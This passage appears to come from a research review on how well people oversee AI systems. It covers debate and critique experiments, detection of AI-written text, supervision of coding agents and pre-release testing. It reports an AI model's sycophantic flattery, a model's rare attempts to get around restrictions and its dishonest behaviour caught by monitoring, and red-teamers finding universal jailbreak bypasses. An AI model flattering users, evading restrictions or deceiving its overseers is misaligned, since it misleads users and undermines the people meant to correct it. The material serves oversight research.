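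Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) used hard reading questions and found that debates of one or two turns didn't help the judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters, and debate again helped the human judges.

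Two newer experiments measured people's accuracy before and after a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges heard three rounds of argument about COVID-19 claims and could question either side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person read one debate.

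One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. One side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

| Experiment | What the judge got | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | about 11 minutes, with questions | 63.2% | 70.1% |
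| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | about 11 minutes, with questions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | at most about 600 words to read | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | three rounds, with questions | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The third row pools the 324 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again. Carro and colleagues' headline result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That group's initial accuracy was unusually low, and its final accuracy isn't reliably better than guessing. Among all 324, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance.

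The answer key is a possible weakness because no experts checked the statements. For example, Carro and colleagues count as true the background belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed person could fairly dispute. They used these broad beliefs to sort people into groups and scored accuracy on narrower statements, so the effect on the results is probably limited.

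Consultancy also left judges' confidence less well matched to their accuracy than debate did. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy judges' confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy judges would have scored better by answering "50%" every time, which gives a score of 0.25.

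Judges can benefit from a debate that takes only a few minutes to read, which doesn't fit the idea that early debates failed because the judges were rushed. Carro and colleagues' judges gained about ten points from six-hundred-word debates, which take two or three minutes to read. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent around 11 minutes per debate and gained seven. The starting points and topics differ, so this doesn't prove that shorter debates are just as good.

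The number of turns might matter more. The debates that failed had one or two turns, while both of these had three. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants read one AI-written argument for each answer before chatting, in effect a one-turn debate. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants and did better on the questions it had got wrong. But the analysis of those questions was unplanned, and their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher (73% against 69%). Opposing arguments seem to reduce deference even in one turn, though perhaps not enough to measurably raise overall accuracy when the model is usually right.

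Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while judges with a single adviser did worse as the adviser got stronger. This would make sense if a strong opponent is the main protection against a strong speaker.

There's less evidence that the judge's skill is what matters. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and those with sceptical views equally, by seven points. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were less sure of their first answer gained about four points more than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

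Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges facts they don't have. This would explain why debate succeeded in the experiments with a hidden text, where the debaters were the judge's only source, and in their own, where few people knew much about the topic. It's the most convincing explanation so far, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives by giving people the same debates and randomly varying the reading time, the number of turns and the facts available.

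Adding more people is a cheap way to get more out of each debate. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges in threes after the fact and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time after the debates. If individuals are right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of three should be right

p²(3 − 2p) ≈ 63%

of the time, so the vote did what the formula predicts. Discussion added nothing. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes after a debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

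### Pointing judges to the evidence

Running a debate on every output takes a lot of resources, and a simpler aid is an AI-written critique that lists an output's faults. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested such critiques early on. According to Wen and colleagues, that study used subtle, misleading errors, unlike most later ones. CriticGPT, a critic that McAleese and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI, found more faults than individual people did, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

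Critiques can also lead people to look in the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions. The AI reviews had redirected their attention. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time who follows up a list of minor faults has less time to find a serious one that the list omits.

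Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception, and the model was better than the people at most of them. People got this help only on the questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy on those questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

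On a test set of 122 questions, that lead over the model amounts to less than one question. Most of the gain came from copying the model. People improved by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong. The second figure, which is the relevant one for catching errors, wasn't statistically significant. The model was right on only 38% of the questions, but those questions accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain.

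A second method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts that the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't help with deception. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether someone in it was lying.

Help works better when it shortens a search and leaves the verdict to the person judging. The clearest example comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where attorneys check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A case has about 55 pages and over a dozen legal requirements, and the attorneys average four minutes per case, or about four seconds a page. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should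 have stopped the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before approval.

They then built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passages it relies on in the original documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most on requirements that take a lot of searching, cutting errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. Students still relied on some wrong recommendations. But a highlighted sentence takes seconds to check, whereas people who spent 20 minutes on GPT-4's argument about Lojban grammar were still fooled.

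Judges can't find some flaws by reading an AI's output, however much time they have. For example, advice about which product to buy may look fine until the buyer finds out that the product lacks a feature they need. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues propose having people rate an AI's advice after they see its simulated consequences, which gives them information they couldn't get from the advice alone.

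Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind most directly separated the effect of evidence from the effect of a verdict. Their participants checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They could search the web and took about two and a half minutes per sentence. An AI fact-checker was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

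This division of labour depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it's likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues tried the same thing across their wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points over the model alone, because the model's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. There was also less to gain, since people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

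Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people check the sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If people were still checking the same 280 sentences, their accuracy on those must have risen to about 85%, though some of the improvement could have come from practice.

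As the raters became more experienced, the quotations stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that included a verdict made them less accurate. Beginners gain from being shown where to look, but raters who have learned to find good sources get little from a list of them, and a wrong verdict can still lead them to abandon a correct answer. An organisation that tests an aid on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has started to make them less accurate, unless it repeats the comparison with the same people a few months later.

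## Observations of frequent users and the public

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and the longest a few weeks. People who work with AI every day see its output for months, usually without anyone scoring their judgments. Researchers can't easily assign months of experience at random, so they compare people who already use AI a lot with people who don't. These two groups may also differ in other ways.

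### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or a language model. The human articles were non-fiction pieces of under 1,000 words from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The freelancers saw the articles in random order and wrote a paragraph explaining each judgment. They earned \$2 per article, or about \$15 to \$30 an hour, so each article took roughly four to eight minutes.

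Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. The other four used them only for other tasks or not at all. The first batch had 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o:

| | Five frequent users | Four others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles caught | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

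(Elsewhere the paper gives the false alarm rates as 3.3% and 52.5%. The 3.3% matches the five individual results and would put the frequent users' d′ at about 3.3.)

The frequent users reached a sensitivity above 3 without any training or feedback on which articles they had misjudged. That is about twice the sensitivity people reached after Dawel and colleagues' hour-long course on faces.

The other four took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles had more errors. The frequent users knew which particular words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure (such as lists of exactly three things) in 36%, grammar in 25%, and quotations in 22%. Quotations were a clue because every source in an AI article tends to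 speak in the same formal voice as the article itself.

These cues include flaws, such as an invented quotation or a vague, upbeat ending, and features that are not flaws, such as perfect grammar. The readers rarely mentioned factual accuracy in their explanations, so they could recognise an AI article by its tone without checking whether it was true.

One sign of AI writing, the overuse of certain names, can't be found in a single article. The name Emily or Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Someone who reads five GPT-4o articles has a 94% chance of seeing one of these names in at least two of them. All five frequent users read 30 articles by each model, but only one noticed the names. Repeated exposure to a detail doesn't guarantee that readers will notice it, even if they are experienced and looking for signs of AI.

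### The reader who stopped seeing AI

The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60 articles. In one, GPT-4o's articles had been automatically paraphrased. In another, the AI articles came from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers for lists of the clues they used, compiled these into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone following it.

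One reader, Annotator 3, did well until o1-pro arrived:

| AI articles by | Caught by Annotator 3 | Caught by the other four, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93% | 95% |
| o1-pro | 17% | 95% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the clues | 0% | 93% |

Annotator 3 treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro uses them often. In the last batch, this reader flagged only one of 60 articles as AI-generated, and a person had written it. Informal language never came up in this reader's explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, but it came up in most of the explanations for o1-pro. The reader received no feedback, which would probably have exposed the problem within a few articles.

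A majority vote of the five was still wrong on only one of the 300 articles, about what independent errors would produce. In the hardest batch, the readers individually caught 90%, 87%, 0%, 100% and 93% of the AI articles. If they missed articles independently, at least three of them would catch an AI article 97% of the time. Their errors were probably close to independent because they looked for different things. For example, one concentrated on how an article flows and another on whether the quotations sound natural. Voting helped here because most of the voters were right, unlike with the rare cancerous cells.

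### Whether exposure caused the skill

Russell and colleagues began with five people of varied backgrounds. One, who edited AI-written text every day, scored nearly perfectly, while the other four scored close to chance. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the top scorer's, and all four did about as well as the top scorer on the same articles.

The top performer suggested the idea, so it can be tested only on the other eight people. The four who were good at the task were exactly the four recruited for their background. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so if background had nothing to do with skill, the chance of this match would be 1 in 70. The link is therefore probably real, even in such a small group.

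But people who edit for a living also have practice in noticing word choice and rhythm, apart from any exposure to AI, and might have done well the first time they saw a chatbot's prose. An earlier study that Milička and colleagues cite gives this some support. Experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at recognising AI-written student essays, but only when the essays were good, apparently because the teachers didn't expect a machine to write badly on purpose.

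Natural ability may also matter. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that people who are better at telling similar objects apart are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. If something similar is true of text, people with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors. They would then see a lot of AI text because they are skilled, rather than become skilled by seeing it.

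The readers' results are a partial test of the exposure theory. Three of the five had never used Claude but still caught at least 97% of its articles. A fourth, who hadn't used it either, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and had a false alarm rate that rose from zero to 30%. This reader relied more than the others on overused words, and Claude overuses different ones. Familiarity with a model therefore seems to matter mainly for people who rely on its vocabulary to detect it. None of the five had seen o1-pro's writing before, and four of them detected it about as well, although they were less confident.

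A proper test would recruit editors who have never used a chatbot, randomly assign half to edit AI drafts and half to edit human drafts for a few months, and have both groups judge the same articles before and after.

### Why Czech readers didn't benefit

Milička and colleagues expected frequent AI users to do better in their experiment with Czech texts. They asked their 254 participants how often they worked with AI, on an eight-point scale from every day to never, but frequency of use did not predict accuracy. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but an advantage as large as the one in Russell and colleagues' table would be hard to miss in a group that size, if it included enough heavy AI users.

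The kind of use is the most likely explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day gets the same score on a frequency scale as someone who rewrites its drafts every day. Russell and colleagues' weaker group, which included people who used language models but not for writing, did no better than chance. Editing requires attention to wording, which someone looking for a recipe can ignore.

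The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long. If each 100 words gives a reader an independent piece of evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of the length, so a text ten times as long would multiply d′ by about 3.2. The Czech readers' d′ would rise from 0.19 to 0.6 without feedback and from 0.55 to 1.7 with it, still far below 3.

This probably understates what a full article offers, because a short extract lacks some cues. One of Russell and colleagues' readers described going to the end of a GPT-4o article and finding a "testament" that served as a "beacon of hope". The Czech passages were taken from longer texts and often had no ending. But length alone can't be enough, since the four people who rarely or never wrote with AI also read the whole articles. A longer text may help only those who know what to look for.

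Language could also contribute, because English speakers have had many chances to read that chatbots often use the word "delve", while Czech readers may not know the equivalents in their language. The texts also differed in style. In the Czech experiment, GPT-4o continued human texts in the same style across many genres, while the models in Russell and colleagues' study wrote whole news and magazine articles from a headline. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so any ranking of their importance would be a guess.

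### What the public can spot

Most people don't edit AI drafts, but almost everyone online has seen AI pictures. If casual exposure taught people to recognise them, accuracy should rise over the years, unless the pictures improve faster than people learn to spot them.

Published figures seem to show that people are getting worse at identifying AI-generated images as newer models are released. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das of the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults correctly identify about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a Microsoft quiz in which over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in one week of August 2024. Participants were right 62% of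 the time, which falls between the two Epoch AI figures.

The figures of 71%, 62% and 54% don't form a trend because they don't measure the same thing. Das sorts images by the age of the model that made them. The quiz figure comes from people playing in a single week and combines several generators of different ages, including GANs. It also includes real photographs, while Das's figures are for AI images. The quiz players were volunteers from around the world, not a sample of US adults.

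The mix of images also affects scores. About 68% of the images that quiz players saw were AI-made, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 68%, higher than the public did. The totals imply that players caught 63% of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 40% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. Similarly, catching 54% of fakes is close to chance only if the false alarm rate is also near 54%. It gives a d′ of 0.2 if people wrongly flag 46% of real photographs, but nearly 0.8 if they flag only 25%.

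Researchers' choice of images can affect results more than any trend, as the gap between Pavão's findings and Kim and Kim's showed for models from the same year. Roca and colleagues deliberately mixed easy and hard images in proportions that varied by generator, and warn against using their results to rank generators.

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to show the same images to a new sample of people every year, so that any improvement came from the viewers and not from changes in the images.

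Players found images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion easier to judge than GAN faces or real photographs in which AI had replaced one object. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have grown used to the polished, studio-like style of the famous generators. The uneven mix of images weakens this argument, and there are other explanations. GAN faces fooled people before any of those generators became popular, and a photograph with one replaced object is mostly real.

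The real photographs are better evidence that people react to style. Of more than 1,000 images, over 80% of players misjudged only three, all of them real. The hardest, which only 12.6% got right, shows American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, under a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of a fast shutter speed. People who have learned that AI images look dramatic and polished will wrongly flag photographs like this one and miss AI images made to look like amateur snapshots, which newer generators can produce on request.

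Age is another rough proxy for experience with AI images, because young adults have probably seen and made more of them than older people. In the latest of three surveys by the research firm Conjointly, described in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, people aged 18 to 29 were right about 57% of AI images and 55% of real ones, compared with 49% and 43% for those aged 65 and over. The differences weren't statistically significant, and even the younger group's d′ was only about 0.3.

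### Confidence grows more easily than skill

In the summer of 2025, 57% of 1,509 US adults surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether content was AI-generated, according to Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*.

*People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes an experiment by UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University that compared people's confidence with their performance. The researchers removed faces with obvious flaws and tested 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers. Ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and super-recognisers did only slightly better than ordinary participants, but people were consistently confident.

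Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, thinks familiarity is partly to blame. In her view, people have played with tools like ChatGPT or DALL-E, whose pictures are easier to recognise than the most realistic faces, and assume the skill carries over. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the confidence of people who use such tools with that of non-users. Another explanation, from Pavão, is that people remember the fakes they caught and never find out about the ones that fooled them. Everyday exposure gives people little feedback, and almost all of it comes from their successes.

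Gilbert's article also suggests that the skill can't easily be taught. Dawel and colleagues' own course, published four months later, is strong evidence against that, at least for StyleGAN faces.

Confidence is also a poor way to choose reviewers. In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent users were nearly always right while the others did about as well as chance, yet the frequent users were only about a third of a point more confident on a five-point scale.

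### How people supervise coding agents over time

Users of coding agents already know that an AI did the work, so their task is closer to error detection. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could approve everything automatically and could interrupt it while it was working.

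| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

(A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change of strategy, in which new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

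The same figures may have explanations other than learning. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Most new users never work at that pace, and those who do may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from selection.

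Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. A language model sorted 500,000 of them by cause, and 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. If the 32% is the same for new and experienced users, new users step in with context or corrections on about 1.6% of turns and experienced users on about 2.9%.

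Even a rise in corrections doesn't necessarily mean that users miss fewer errors. Suppose a new user's agent makes a serious mistake in 6% of turns, and the user catches it in 2% of turns. Later the same person takes on harder projects. The agent now makes a serious mistake in 12% of turns, and the user catches it in 3% of turns. Corrections have gone up by half, but the hit rate has fallen from a third to a quarter. The hit rate can't be calculated from approvals and interruptions alone, because neither shows how many mistakes the agent made.

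Anthropic later measured missed errors directly, in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

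In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how well they review, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. If the testers refused harmless requests about 3% of the time, as users refuse requests in general, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. That would mean they had some ability to recognise a dangerous command but a strong tendency to approve, much like the people who searched for rare targets.

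People approve less readily when they have something more substantial to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan describes a whole approach before any work has been done, while a permission request interrupts the work for approval of a single command.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement combined with a growing expectation that every request is safe. However, testers who approve requests without reading them also get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Randomizing how many requests each tester sees before the dangerous one would remove that problem. Recording how many months each tester had used a coding agent would also show whether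 experienced users, who interrupt more often, miss fewer dangerous commands.

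## Records of testing before and after release

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers approved because it had planted them. Before a real release, nobody knows which flaws a model has, so developers often learn what their testing missed only when people start using the model. Some developers and government evaluators have published accounts of this. These accounts can't establish causes the way an experiment can, because nobody reran a release with longer testing for comparison. But they cover real models, tested by people with good reason to find flaws.

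### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, users noticed that the chatbot now agreed with them about all kinds of things, even where an assistant would normally push back, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

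By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and testing in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

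Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. No one explicitly identified sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

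OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good, which it now says was "the wrong call".

### Time, measurement or judgment

The public recognised the problem within about three days, so short testing probably doesn't fully explain why it was missed. A thumbs-up does record only the first reaction, and people who enjoy a compliment at first may tire of constant praise after a month, but recognising this problem didn't take months of use. Release brought in far more people with more varied conversations, and they could compare notes in public. Users would probably still have approved if the same trial had run for another week.

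The choice of measure explains more, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then used the same kind of data to help judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it in a trial even if its answers are no better, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI overruled people who had noticed something real. How bad that decision was depends on how often the same testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose one update in five has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 40% of the sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a one-in-three chance of having a serious flaw. That is high enough to justify waiting a week to find out what the testers had noticed, though not to justify cancelling every such update.

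The changes OpenAI promised address all three explanations. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the test metrics look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. To find out which change matters most, OpenAI could give new testers the withdrawn model and its predecessor without saying which is which, and randomly vary how long they have and whether anyone asks them about excessive agreement.

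### Goblins in the metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that was harmless in any one answer and took months to trace, whereas the sycophantic update could be irritating within a single conversation. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

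Software that counts words can easily detect that rise, but it is nearly impossible to notice by reading answers. If the share of answers containing "goblin" had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, a tester who read 1,000 answers from the new model would have only a 24% chance of seeing the word at all. However, somebody had to think of looking for the word before software could count it.

OpenAI didn't find the rise in goblin mentions especially alarming until GPT-5.4 produced many more. It then found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making goblins about 78 times as frequent in their responses as in everyone else's. The reward for sounding nerdy had favoured responses that mentioned creatures, and the pattern had spread to other responses. OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training.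 Employees knew what to look for by the time they tried GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool, and they noticed the goblins immediately.

### A 24-hour check

Time was a more serious constraint in testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks). Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its own systems, so it kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

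A day of testing might miss such things because they are rare. Anthropic's monitoring software detected attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. Even at exactly those rates, by the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of encountering the first kind of behaviour and 1.5 million for the second, and they would also have to recognise it.

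Anthropic says the short window encouraged its team to focus on blatant failures, but it also describes two other limits on the testing. Only a small group had access, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it later would be. The automated tester also had difficulty simulating the very long working sessions where Anthropic was most worried about problems. Another day with the same people and tools would not have fixed either limit. Anthropic plans to repeat the check with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the real tools.

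Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents involved earlier versions of the model. The later monitoring caught these problems in time for Anthropic to adjust the model's training, which reduced them in the final version but didn't eliminate them.

### What an hour of red-teaming finds

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) contains an unusually detailed record of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. At Anthropic's request, 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. At each turn they saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure.

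The workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so the whole effort took at most about 3,900 hours. They rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, which is at least 3.5 successes an hour. But other people often disagreed about what counted as a success. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

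Testers can also have a high success rate while finding few different flaws. Anthropic paid by the task, and some workers earned more by repeating one kind of request with a few words changed. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the record largely reflects what those 50 thought of trying. Nobody tested whether the models would write harmful code, although their training data included code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of failures that the workers had missed.

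Recent records mostly report how long experts need to find flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal bypass, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes on the older system and over 7 hours on the newer one. The institute has found a universal bypass in every system it has tested.

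A 42-fold difference between two single measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. If the time to a find varies as the waiting time for a random event does, two tests of the same system would differ by at least that much about

2 / (1 + 42) ≈ 5%

of the time. The details make luck a less likely explanation here, because the testers broke the older system with a weakness that was already public and had to develop something new for the other.

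Safeguards can also be strong in one area and weak in another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts 5 hours of work for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A team that spent its time on the best-defended area could greatly overestimate the safeguards of the whole system.

When a tester finds nothing in an hour, the result is therefore hard to interpret. If a weakness takes an expert 10 minutes to find on average, the expert will almost certainly find it within the hour. If it takes 7 hours on average, the expert will find nothing in the first hour 87% of the time, and a less skilled tester may never find it.

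Suppose one tester in five would need an hour on average to find a certain flaw, and the other four would need 100 hours. A manager who can't tell them apart has ten hours of testing to assign:

| How the ten hours are used | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| One tester for ten hours | 72% |
| Ten testers for an hour each | 24% |

The total time is the same, but a single tester is probably a slow one, and extra hours help slow testers very little. This comparison ignores the time each person needs to learn the system, which favours using fewer testers. The number of flaws found per hour depends on the testers as much as on the model, so a falling rate is good evidence of a safer model only if the testers are at least as skilled as before, and even then the rate may have fallen because they ran out of ideas.

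### Forecasting the worst cases

No practical test covers nearly as many requests as a popular chatbot receives. If 1,000 outputs show no flaws, the flaw rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this limit by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing a failure.

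A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of giving a particular answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
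3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is (one prompt in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest values follow a regular pattern regardless of how the other values are distributed.

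In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplied −ln p by three-quarters. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
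| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would include some that fail about one time in 20.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts per topic, made forecasts from a small share of them and compared those forecasts with the results from the rest. Most of these tests concerned dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, including sets of only 100 prompts, it was that close in 72% of cases.

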